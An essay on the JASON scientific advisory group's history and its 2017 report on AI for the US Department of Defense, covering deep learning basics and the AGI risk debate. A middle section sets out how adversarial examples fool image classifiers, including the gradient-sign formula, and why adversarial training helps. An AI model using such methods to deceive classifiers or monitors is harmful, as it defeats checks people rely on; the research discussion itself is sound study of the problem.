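# The JASON advisory group and its 2017 report on artificial intelligence for the US Department of Defense

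## The JASON group and its studies, 1958 to 2016

JASON is a group of American scientists, mostly university professors, who spend several weeks each summer answering technical questions for the US government. The members, who call themselves Jasons, choose new members themselves and hold security clearances. Most of the questions they answer have concerned defence, including nuclear weapons, submarines, missile defence and sensors. The name comes from the Jason of Greek myth and is not an acronym. In January 2017 the group published a report on artificial intelligence for the US Department of Defense (DoD). By then JASON had been advising the Pentagon for 57 years, and the report owed much of its standing to that history.

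Much of what is known about JASON from the inside comes from its members. The American Institute of Physics holds a set of oral histories with early members, most of them from the 1980s. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner interviewed 36 Jasons for her book *The Jasons* (2006), "roughly half of the membership" according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), a non-profit that collects JASON reports. Panofsky (2006), a Jason since 1965, noted in a review also titled *The Jasons* that she left the story of some critical events unfinished, mainly out of deference to the people she had interviewed. The evidence for JASON's influence therefore comes mostly from Jasons, and claims that the influence was large should be read with that in mind.

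### From Sputnik to Los Alamos

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US government sought help from scientists. In 1958 three senior Princeton academics, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, organised a summer programme called Project 137. Some 23 scientists heard about military problems and looked for solutions. One participant, Nick Christofilos, proposed a way to reach submerged submarines by radio. Another participant, the mathematician Marvin Stern, told Aaserud (1987), in *Interview of Marvin Stern*, that the system that eventually resulted was little better than a doorbell, because it carried so little data that a submarine still had to come up for the actual message.

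Wheeler wanted a permanent laboratory to follow, but the plan failed because neither he nor the younger theorist Marvin "Murph" Goldberger would direct it. Goldberger planned instead to open a private consulting firm with Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner. They had already named it Theoretical Physics Incorporated.

Stern had noticed that the same people sat on many defence committees. He wanted to show young academics the problems and see how they would approach them, and he admitted that he also hoped to get them hooked. He flew to Los Alamos with Charles Townes, a physicist who had become vice-president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). IDA was a non-profit through which the Pentagon could employ civilian experts outside the civil service. The would-be consultants agreed at Los Alamos in December 1959 to work under IDA instead of founding a company.

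According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), about 20 physicists, nearly all theorists, began work in January 1960. The Pentagon called the venture Project Sunrise, but Goldberger's wife Mildred disliked the name and suggested Jason.

The Jasons' first studies dealt with missile defence and nuclear test bans. They asked whether a satellite could detect the infrared glow of an enemy missile at launch, whether a seismometer could tell a bomb test from an earthquake, and whether testing inside a cave would muffle the signal. These were physics questions with consequences for policy. Officially, the Jasons have kept to technical questions ever since.

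### How a study gets done

David Katcher, JASON's first executive secretary, told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of David Katcher*, that nobody wrote task orders in the early years. Instead, officers gave briefings, members who sat on the president's science committee brought problems from there, and Katcher picked up others around IDA. Members took on problems they thought they could do something interesting and useful with, probably putting interest first, and they worked best in pairs.

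Recruitment was also informal. Members proposed people they knew, and the steering committee more or less decided. Katcher supposed that, because getting a clearance took so long, someone would first inquire discreetly about a candidate and lose interest if trouble seemed likely.

By 2011 JASON ran more like a business. Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 scientists, all with top-secret clearances, meeting for six weeks in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government sponsors. The questions had to be specific and answerable, and the answers had to rest on equations and arguments from first principles, without policy advice. Members earned $850 a day in 2004, perhaps a tenth of what industry would have offered. Physicists had fallen to only half the membership, and about one in ten members was a woman.

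JASON's main advantage over its sponsors' other sources of advice is that its members don't need the work. DoD picks its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry, and an advisory board that depends on an agency may hesitate to reject the agency's favourite project. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that handing JASON an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion". A JASON review ended the Army's plan for a tank-mounted rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric current. The Jasons agreed that such a gun could outshoot ordinary artillery, but not that anyone could make it small enough for a tank. In 2008 intelligence staff asked whether high-frequency gravitational waves might threaten national security. The Jasons replied that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat.

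It is much harder to say how often such advice changes anything. JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies. Its members believe they have saved the government billions, but Finkbeiner makes clear that this is speculation. The physicist Steven Weinberg mentioned the lack of feedback in the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Steven Weinberg* (1991) and explained why he had quit.

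Other organisations have always handled JASON's administration, including its travel, security and money. IDA did this first, followed by the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) and then the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Accounts differ on when MITRE took over. Peter Lobner writes that it has managed JASON's contracts since the late 1970s. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, a record in a shared catalogue of archives, lists IDA from 1959 to 1972, SRI from 1973 to 1982 and MITRE from 1983 onwards. The best first-hand evidence is the American Institute of Physics' oral history of Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist and early JASON member. He discussed both moves in April 1986, so MITRE must have been in place by then, which is consistent with either date. 1983 is more likely because the catalogue record accounts for every year,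 while Lobner gives only a rough period.

MITRE manages and operates JASON under an umbrella contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Sponsors order studies separately under that contract, including sponsors outside DoD, such as the Department of Energy. Although JASON is known for its independence, an Army contract notice in SAM Daily's *Notice of Intent* (2013) describes it as a "JASON Program, operated by the MITRE Corporation". Whoever controls the main contract can also cut off every other sponsor, as Pentagon offices nearly did in 2002 and again in 2019.

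### Vietnam

In the summer of 1966 the Jasons looked for an alternative to the American bombing campaigns in the Vietnam War, which one of their studies had found ineffective. Their August report proposed a barrier of sensors to cut South Vietnam off from the north. Aircraft would drop the sensors along the infiltration routes, the sensors would detect people moving, and other aircraft would bomb them. The Jasons meant the barrier to reduce violence by deterring infiltration. The military never fully deployed it. The Air Force used the sensors to help relieve the siege of Khe Sanh and then, Panofsky writes, to assist the bombing campaign that the barrier's designers had hoped to curb.

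Freeman Dyson, a physicist and JASON member in those years, later said that JASON proper had not done this work and attributed it to a group called JASON East, but the evidence is against him. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman remembers spending most of the main session of the summer study on the problem and helping to write the barrier report there. Panofsky, also a member at the time, calls the barrier JASON's most controversial contribution. Perhaps a second group contributed, but JASON would still be responsible for the idea.

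Dyson certainly did help write the other Vietnam study, with Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright. According to Weinberg, in *Making the Case Against Calamity*, they heard rumours in 1966 that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in Vietnam or Laos. Some of the Jasons were appalled, but the report, dated March 1967, treats the question in purely military terms. It assumes that the war stays in the region and that nobody launches a strategic strike. Even so, the authors concluded, nuclear weapons would do little against an opponent scattered over the countryside. If the other side then got such weapons and replied in kind, the result would be a disaster for the Americans, who in the worst case would lose practically all their ability to fight in Vietnam.

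Weinberg later admitted that the authors had expected roughly this result from the beginning, and that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected a different one. This is awkward for a group valued for neutral analysis. It shows that a Jason's politics can affect the choice of question, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong. Katcher similarly said that politics never intruded on the work but may have influenced what people chose to work on. Seymour Deitchman said that, to his knowledge, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the report. That is one insider's memory, and it doesn't prove that the report was the cause.

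The report was secret, but its title, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, and its authors' names got out soon after it began to circulate. Somebody wrote "Steven Weinberg, war criminal" in front of the house in Berkeley where he had been living. Weinberg could not reply that the report argued against using tactical nuclear weapons, because its contents were still secret. He explained this in *What is JASON?* after the government had released the report.

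The barrier drew larger protests. In June 1972 young French scientists chased the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France, where he had come to lecture on elementary particles. They had asked about his work for the Pentagon, and he had answered, "I am not free to answer", according to the protest booklet *Science Against the People*, available online from Parallel Narratives. At Trieste that year some 300 people confronted five Jasons, as the activist group Science for the People reported. Someone burned down MacDonald's garage. Most American physicists stayed out of the protests. When activists took a protest statement round a conference of more than 700 scientists that September, 21 signed, most of them Europeans.

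Some members had already left JASON. Sam Treiman, a founder, left in 1968 and returned in 1979, according to SNAC's *Oral history interview with Sam B. Treiman* (1986). Henry Kendall left in about 1973 and put his energy into the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned on the dangers of nuclear weapons.

The remaining group moved from IDA to SRI and took on new sponsors, including the Navy, the CIA, NASA and the new Department of Energy. After some acrimony, it also began to admit people who were not physicists. Oceanographers and computer scientists had joined by the end of the 1980s. Biologists followed in the 1990s, and the group held training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA.

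### Who picks the Jasons

Officials had disliked JASON's way of choosing members from the start. Katcher spent part of his seven years fending off proposals for fixed terms and rotation, which he thought ignored the value of treating each member as a unique resource. Stern, who was less sure, visited a summer session a few years after the founding, saw the people he had started with, and wondered where the new members were.

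A dispute over membership nearly ended the group in 2002. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for ambitious research, had funded JASON from the beginning, and other agencies paid the group through DARPA's contract. Late in 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The Jasons refused because they judged that the three fell short of their standards. DARPA then cancelled its $1.5 million contract, and a spokesperson said that the group was too focused on physics and could not adjust to the world after the cold war. *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) quotes the physicist Roy Schwitters, who called the criticism "nonsense" and pointed to the biologists, chemists and computer scientists JASON had admitted.

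DARPA was partly right about JASON's missing expertise, since physicists still made up half the membership nine years later. But it could have asked for more engineers, say, and let JASON choose them. Instead it insisted on three particular people, and several Jasons read that as a bid for control of the agenda. DARPA would not discuss the matter. Representative Rush Holt wrote to congressional leaders on JASON's behalf, and on 10 May 2002 the office that oversees DARPA signed a new contract for $3.3 million, again with MITRE as manager, as Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported. JASON kept its right to choose its members and remained a group of tenured professors from research universities, without the Silicon Valley executives.

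### Carbon dioxide, warheads and data

JASON began working on climate models in 1977, for the Department of Energy. Its report of April 1979, *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, covers the sources of the gas and how it divides among the air, living things and the ocean. It also predicts warming from a large increase in the gas, and estimates the effect on average ground temperature at each latitude. MacDonald, who led the modelling, became convinced that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet dangerously and spent decades saying so in public. Katcher, who later worked on the same problem elsewhere, thought others in the field took a while to absorb the Jasons' climate papers because they were written too tersely. The group did not settle on one view, and three of its chairs, William Nierenberg, William Happer and Steven Koonin, later cast doubt on climate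 science or on policies to limit fossil fuels. A JASON report gives the judgement of its writers, and other members need not agree.

The group's work on nuclear weapons had a clearer effect. In 1995 the Department of Energy needed to know whether it could trust its warheads without testing them. The Jasons reviewed the evidence for each type of weapon due to stay in service and considered whether further underground tests, at various yield limits, would add much confidence. They found that very small tests would provide little information and that the weapons could be considered reliable without testing. Finkbeiner and SNAC both credit the study with making it possible for President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate never ratified.

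After nuclear testing ended, the concern shifted to ageing warheads. In 2006 the Jasons reviewed the government's nearly complete assessment of the lifetime of plutonium "pits", the cores of weapons' first stages. Their 2007 review of the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead helped to end that project. In 2009 they examined the changes that build up in warheads through age and life-extension programmes, and saw no need for a new generation of weapons. Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that JASON had so far found the stockpile free of disease. Congress came to rely on such reviews, and has sometimes refused to renew funding for a stockpile programme until JASON has examined it.

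Two studies of data are closer in subject to the 2017 report. *Data Analysis Challenges* (2008) concerned the large volume of data from military and intelligence sensors. DoD wanted fundamentally different ways of handling it, and the Jasons compared its needs with those of other fields that rely on large data sets. *Rare Events* (2009) addressed the prediction of catastrophic terrorism, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The problem here was too little data, because statistical models learn from past cases and there are few or none for such attacks. The Jasons concluded that the attacks were unpredictable, and they were surprised at how few good data sets existed.

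In 2010 the Pentagon asked the Jasons whether cybersecurity has underlying principles, as physics does, that would let people study it as a science. *Science of Cyber-Security*, dated that November, recommended that DoD support research in the field. In a 2009 study of DoD's basic research, the budget category known as 6.1, the Jasons had described an exodus of scientific and technical talent over the previous decade. Aftergood (2010), in *JASON*, summed up their diagnosis in the headline as "broken". The 2017 report on AI would deal with the same budget category.

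### Getting hold of the reports

Half or more of JASON's output is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* puts the unclassified share at about half, while Finkbeiner estimates that as much as three-quarters is secret.

Sponsors release some of the rest themselves, and others come out through the press or records requests. The newsletter Secrecy News obtained a 2006 study on weaning the military off fossil fuels (Federation of American Scientists, 2006), and BuzzFeed obtained a redacted report on the mysterious sounds that American diplomats had reported in Cuba. The 1967 nuclear report came out in 2002 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The practical source for most readers is the Federation of American Scientists' online archive, which Steven Aftergood maintained. It runs from the barrier report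 of 1966 to two studies dated January 2022 and includes the 2017 report on AI.

A request under the Freedom of Information Act can also lead the government to classify a study. This happened to JASON's 2018 study of satellite performance, which had been unclassified, though for official use only.

Aftergood filed a request on 13 January 2015, and the Department of Defense (2021) sent its final response on 16 February 2021. The search had found 528 pages. The Pentagon's JASON programme manager withheld all of them under a law that protects technical data with military or space uses. Aftergood had 90 days to appeal.

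## The 2016 study: how deep learning works and why it is hard to engineer

JASON studied artificial intelligence in the summer of 2016 at the request of Stephen Welby, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Welby's office saw AI as central to a possible "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to give the United States an edge over rivals of nearly equal strength. Nuclear weapons had been the first offset and precision-guided weapons the second. The third would include systems that react faster than people, joint decision-making by people and machines, and networked weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

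JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) includes an appendix with the group's instructions from Welby's office. The office argued that robots worked well in narrow, orderly settings but coped badly with the open, uncertain ones that matter most to DoD. It thought better machines would need a science of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines able to perform any intellectual task a human can. It asked whether anyone had made the breakthroughs such machines would need to acquire knowledge, and whether reasoning and planning in uncertain surroundings had advanced enough. It also asked whether scientists understood social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust, and whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted. JASON replied to the last question that verification was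 "at present, immature".

Most of the report explains deep learning, the technique behind most of AI's recent progress, to technical readers who are not computer scientists. Seventeen people briefed the Jasons over three days in June and July. Nine were academics, seven worked for the government, and one, Peter Norvig, came from Google. The briefings were all unclassified, and the Jasons looked only at basic research (6.1) and heard nothing about weapons programmes in development. One speaker from industry seems too few, given JASON's own finding that a growing share of the leading research could be done only by large organisations with big data sets and many processors.

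### How a neural network learns

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple numerical units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, x₁ to xₙ, such as the brightness of the pixels in a picture. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

As JASON describes them, the neurons in the networks of the 1950s and 1960s did little more than compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Stacking such neurons in layers adds nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. These networks could not even learn "exclusive or", the rule that outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes.

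The remedy is to pass z through a function whose graph is not a straight line. An early choice was the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Newer networks mostly use max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. Layers of such neurons can bend and stretch the data. JASON illustrates this with two interlocked spirals that no straight line can separate until a network with four hidden layers has transformed them.

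Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and the training program compares its output a with the right answer y. A simple measure of the error is E = ½(y − a)². The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces E. For a single neuron the rule is:

change in wᵢ = −r(a − y) f′(z) xᵢ

Here r is the learning rate and f′(z) is the slope of the function at z. Suppose z is 0 and the right answer is 1. A sigmoid neuron gives 0.5, and the slope is 0.25. If the input and the learning rate are both 1, the weight goes up by 0.125, and next time the neuron gives about 0.53.

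The training data give no correct output for a neuron in a middle layer, so its error can't be measured directly. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in a 1986 paper, calculates an error signal by working backwards from the network's output. The program takes the error signals of the neurons that a given neuron feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up and multiplies the total by the neuron's own slope. The result is the neuron's error signal, which the program uses to change the weights into that neuron by the same kind of rule as before.

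Deep networks are hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the training signal by a weight and a slope at each layer. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so along a chain of ten neurons with weights of about 1, the signal shrinks at least a millionfold and the early layers barely learn. With large weights, the signal can grow far too large instead.

For images, most designers use convolutional networks, which detect the same small feature anywhere in the picture. In JASON's example, a 5-by-5 window slides over a 28-by-28 image and feeds a layer of 24 by 24 neurons. The neurons all share one set of weights, so the layer has 26 numbers to learn, compared with 452,160 if every neuron had its own connection to every pixel.

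### What changed after 2010

All of these ideas existed by the 1980s. JASON attributes the delay of more than 20 years to a lack of labelled data and fast enough hardware. Training and drawing graphics both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so graphics processors (GPUs) are well suited to training. By JASON's figures, an 18-core conventional processor processed 100 images a second when training AlexNet, an influential image network, while one GPU processed 2,938 and eight processed 19,053.

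The data came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) dates ImageNet to 2009, though JASON says that sets like it were available by 2005. The 2009 date supports JASON's case, because AlexNet won the ImageNet contest only three years later. Entrants sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses matched the true label. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

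JASON used a table of contest networks to show how fast the designs were changing. The version below adds the networks' error rates from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

| Network | Year in JASON's table | Layers | Parameters | Operations | Contest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 7 (should be 8) | 61 million | 1.5 billion | 16.4% |
| VGG16 | 2013 (should be 2014) | 16 | 140 million | 31 billion | 7.3% |
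| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 7 million | 3.2 billion | 6.7% |
| ResNet | 2015 | 152 | 60 million | 22 billion | 3.57% |

The networks got deeper, but their parameter counts did not rise steadily. GoogLeNet beat VGG16 with a twentieth of the parameters. ResNet reached 152 layers by adding connections that bypass layers, which eased the problem of shrinking error signals.

JASON calls all four networks winners, which is wrong for VGG. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) records Clarifai as the 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%. Oxford's VGG team had an error of 15.2% that year. It entered its much deeper network in 2014 and came second to GoogLeNet, as the team reported in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). JASON also makes a smaller error in giving AlexNet two fully connected layers, when it had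 three, for eight layers in all. Neither error weakens the argument about depth.

JASON made a more important mistake when it wrote that the error rate for image *captioning* fell from 25% to about 3% between 2011 and 2015, below the human rate of about 5%. These are the contest's figures for classification, in which the 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%. A caption has to describe what is going on in a picture, which is much harder than getting one of five labels right. The same confusion probably led JASON to claim that computers could caption more than 95% of images as well as the best examples it printed. Even for classification, the human figure is shaky. The contest's organisers, quoted by AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI, said it was an estimate from one annotator who labelled 1,500 images.

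JASON also estimated how long training takes. A training set has 10⁶ to 10⁸ examples, the network goes through the whole set about 10³ times, and processing each example takes 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ operations, for a total of 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. A GPU that performs 10¹³ operations a second would need 10⁵ to 10⁸ seconds, or a little over a day to about three years.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure of a thousand passes is doubtful, because JASON says elsewhere in the report that training typically takes several tens. Fifty passes would cut the range to between an hour and a half and two months, though real GPUs fall well short of their peak speed, which would lengthen these times. JASON's remark that people sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs is a better guide. At the same peak speed, that comes to 1 to 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

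Computing power therefore limited the size of networks, and JASON didn't expect ordinary progress in chip manufacturing to help much. By then, each new generation of chips improved energy efficiency by about 20%, compared with 180% in earlier decades. The Jasons had more hope for better designs, but warned that a specialised chip is not necessarily more efficient. DianNao, a Chinese and French design, used so much energy fetching numbers from memory that it was less efficient than a GPU.

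The other constraint was a lack of labelled data, which JASON called perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning. Engineers could enlarge a small data set by altering its images. Combining five crops, two mirrorings, and five variations each of warping, exposure and colour turns one image into 1,250. Engineers could also take a network that had learned general visual features from ImageNet and retrain only its last layers. For text, JASON devoted one paragraph to training a network to predict the next word of a sentence, the method later used for large language models.

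### The "dogma" and the "ilities"

JASON summed up how deep learning researchers worked as a "dogma" with four parts:

- Use deep networks, the deeper the better, and make them convolutional even if you don't know why.
- Feed in plain lists of numbers and let the network find any structure in them.
- Train on very large data sets and build in few assumptions. With enough data, a network can learn to fly an aircraft without anyone programming the laws of aerodynamics.
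- Accept an approximate answer, and if the system works, don't worry about how.

The Jasons respected the results of deep learning, but they thought it had neglected the "ilities", engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and resistance to attack. A company can accept a photo app that nobody fully understands far more easily than an army can accept such a weapon. The Jasons called this neglect a potential roadblock for DoD, particularly where AI would control lethal systems and someone had to answer for mistakes.

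To judge how far the field had to go, JASON borrowed a scheme from a 1990 paper by the software researcher Mary Shaw. In her account, a technology begins as a craft, practised by virtuosos and talented amateurs. When there is a market for it, it becomes commercial production, in which skilled people follow procedures they know from experience to work. It becomes professional engineering once a science supports it, so that trained people can analyse a design. Ordinary people can then do what used to take a virtuoso, as Shaw puts it in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*.

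JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and urged DoD to help it advance. The Jasons were encouraged by ordinary software, much of which they thought had become real engineering since 1990. Shaw was apparently less sure, since in a 2015 talk covered in InfoQ's *Software* (2015) she was still asking how far software had come towards being an engineering discipline. If software needed more than 25 years to become one, deep learning was unlikely to do so quickly.

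The Jasons suspected that deep learning might never achieve the ilities because, unlike ordinary software, it relies on learned parameters as well as code. Programmers can write and test the code by the usual methods, if they make the effort, but they don't write the millions or billions of parameters. The parameters' values depend on the training data, the order in which the network processed it and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably give different outputs for unusual inputs. JASON concluded that a network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable", and that the ilities may therefore be intrinsically hard to achieve.

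"Unknowable" is too strong, because anyone can run a network on a given input and see the output. Nobody can try every input, but the same is true of most ordinary programs. A programmer can, however, read an ordinary program and work out what it will do in untested cases, and no one could do that with a network's parameters.

### The panda

JASON's main example was a photograph of a panda, which an image network classified correctly with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, and the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

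The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who used GoogLeNet and made the pattern with this formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the error that the network, with parameters θ, makes on picture x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the error would change if each pixel value went up slightly. Back-propagation can find this gradient with little computation. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and ε sets the size of the step. Here ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The attack leaves the weights, which training adjusts to reduce the error, unchanged. It moves each pixel value by one tiny step in whichever direction increases the error.

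JASON described the pattern as the most direct route from the panda region to the gibbon region. That is a misreading, because the formula pushes the picture away from "panda" without specifying a destination. This picture happened to end up in the gibbon region.

The Jasons' explanation of why the trick works also differs from the one in the paper they cite. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 3 million dimensions, and most points in that space look like noise. Pictures of animals occupy thin slices of it, with shapes that JASON thought too complicated for anyone to imagine. JASON argued that in such a space "there will always be pockets which are misclassified".

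Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea of pockets and argued that networks fail because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Changing the input by η changes a weighted sum by w·η, where w is the vector of weights. If every element of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every change increases the sum, which grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With JASON's 3 million inputs and an ε of 0.007, each change is invisible, but the sum grows by 21,000 times the average size of a weight.

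The experiments favour this account. Even very simple models can be fooled, which shouldn't happen if intricate boundaries were the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model with no hidden layers that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. (The change was larger here, an ε of 0.25, but people can still read the digits.) When they varied the size of the step, the wrong answers occurred over long continuous stretches along the attack direction. The same altered input also often fools different networks, which would be strange if each had its own scattered pockets of error. By contrast, a strongly non-linear model misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

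JASON's view was common at the time. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers commonly thought of deep networks as highly non-linear. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* lists "small pockets" among the myths about adversarial examples. JASON was right that real pictures fill only a thin slice of the space. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are correct in that slice and wrong in most of the remaining space, though they did not claim that linearity explains every mistake.

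The correct explanation is worse for DoD in one way, because an enemy can mount an attack with one quick calculation instead of searching for a rare pocket, and an attack built on one network may work on another. But it also makes the problem look less hopeless. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed much of the weakness to researchers' preference for nearly linear networks, which are easy to train. When the team included adversarial examples in the training of a digit-reading network, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise barely helped. The improved network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it was fooled. JASON was therefore right to call these systems easy to attack, but the panda example is poor evidence that they must always be so.

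### Alternatives and the sidelines

JASON worried that the success of deep learning was drawing attention away from other methods, some of which need much less labelled data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated world and learns which ones raise its score. Google's DeepMind had used it to train a system to play old Atari video games using only the pixels and the score, and the system beat people at about half of them.

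Contrary to the dogma, people who design generative models build in what they already know. To recognise handwritten characters, a programmer writes a model of how a pen draws them, including the number of strokes and their likely shapes and positions. The computer then works backwards from an image to the strokes that probably produced it. This let a program learn a new character from a single example.

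JASON's defence example was NET-VISA, which Stuart Russell, one of its briefers, had developed with colleagues. NET-VISA analyses signals from 147 seismic stations that monitor for secret nuclear tests, a problem the Jasons had worked on in their first years. Tests are so rare that there is little training data, so the designers modelled natural earthquakes and built the system to detect events that do not fit the model. JASON reported a prediction that NET-VISA would miss about 60% fewer nuclear events than the existing system, which relied heavily on human analysts.

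The Jasons expected systems that combine neural networks with other techniques to last. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to judge positions quickly and a conventional search to explore possible moves. The Jasons thought a similar combination might help with the "ilities", such as reliability and verifiability, because other components could supervise a neural network and engineers could verify those components by ordinary methods.

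The report also lists fields that JASON did not expect to leap forward:

- capturing the judgement of human experts, other than to label data
- physical and deterministic modelling, such as computer vision based on physics
- direct computation on complex symbolic data
- rule-based systems designed never to make errors
- cognitive systems that imitate biology

JASON called this a collective and subjective judgement and expected people to argue with it. Neural networks had themselves been out of favor for years. The entry on rule-based systems fits badly with the rest of the report, because a component that engineers can trust to supervise a neural network would probably have to come from that field or a related one.

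## The January 2017 report: general intelligence, advice to the Pentagon and reception

Stephen Welby's office had asked JASON about general intelligence, and seven of the 17 briefings had general or human-level intelligence in their titles. In its January 2017 report, JASON called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a small field that was not advancing quickly. It recommended only modest support for AGI and advised the office to put most of its effort elsewhere.

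### The argument about AGI

JASON described AGI as a small field in both researchers and money, but gave no figures. The report names seven subfields of AI and treats AGI as a minor part of one of them, knowledge representation and reasoning. JASON thought AGI's ambitious goal had made it more famous than its size or success warranted.

JASON next argues that the techniques behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly". Its evidence comes mainly from games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov with modest chess knowledge and an enormous amount of blind search. A New York Times article that year argued that Go, unlike chess, would take something like human intuition, and that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016 without any breakthrough in general cognition.

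JASON took the same view in its replies to Welby's office. Asked whether anyone had made the breakthroughs that a general intelligence would need to acquire knowledge, it answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress was still coming one domain at a time. As an example of reasoning in open, uncertain settings, it cited self-driving cars in cities, but added that nobody had built these from elements of general intelligence.

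JASON saw no sign of a revolution in artificial general intelligence like the one in AI. Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat". JASON wrote that such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, because they came from dire predictions about one small area of research.

The history of games shows that beating a champion is poor evidence of general intelligence, but not that the same techniques could never lead to it. It might even suggest that they could. Twice, a computer won a game without the human understanding that people had said the game required, and the same could happen with other tasks.

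The Jasons partly admitted this. They discussed a street photograph of an accordion player with another person nearby. No machine in 2016 could discuss whether that person would put money into the player's tip bag. But JASON saw no clear line between what computer vision could already do and abilities that seemed to need general intelligence. It thought that a large enough data set of human activities might let deep learning discuss that question plausibly. JASON found that AI's successes keep shifting the boundary between AI and AGI.

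This hedge seriously weakens the argument based on the size of the AGI field. If more data could teach a network common sense about people, general abilities might come from mainstream deep learning, and the number of people who call themselves AGI researchers would hardly matter.

### What computer scientists thought

JASON based its claim about "most computer scientists" on AI100, a Stanford project that plans to assess AI at long intervals. It had no survey to support the claim. *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the project's first report, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Its panel of 17 authors, chaired by Stone, studied eight areas of city life, such as transport and healthcare, and left out military uses.

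The panel is a reasonable guide to informed opinion, but it was writing about an *imminent* threat, in a report that looked ahead to 2030. JASON's remark isn't limited to a particular period, and someone who believes that AGI is decades away can still believe that it could be catastrophic.

Stuart Russell, who briefed the Jasons on the prospects for general intelligence in July 2016, held roughly that view. In an article that the website gotcha! reposted, he agreed with AI100 that no threat was imminent, but questioned whether its outlook was too rosy. In November, two months before JASON's report came out, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained the worry in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel who had argued that experts saw no threat. They wrote that a machine needn't be malevolent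 or conscious to be dangerous, because deploying one that pursues its objectives more intelligently than the people who specified them may have unpredictable and irreversible results.

Their evidence also included a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of his respondents, including Russell, said in more than 25 years.

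JASON doesn't mention Bostrom's survey. The survey covered leading AI researchers rather than computer scientists in general, and "bad on balance" is much milder than extinction. Even so, its results make "at best uninformed" a poor description of what experts thought.

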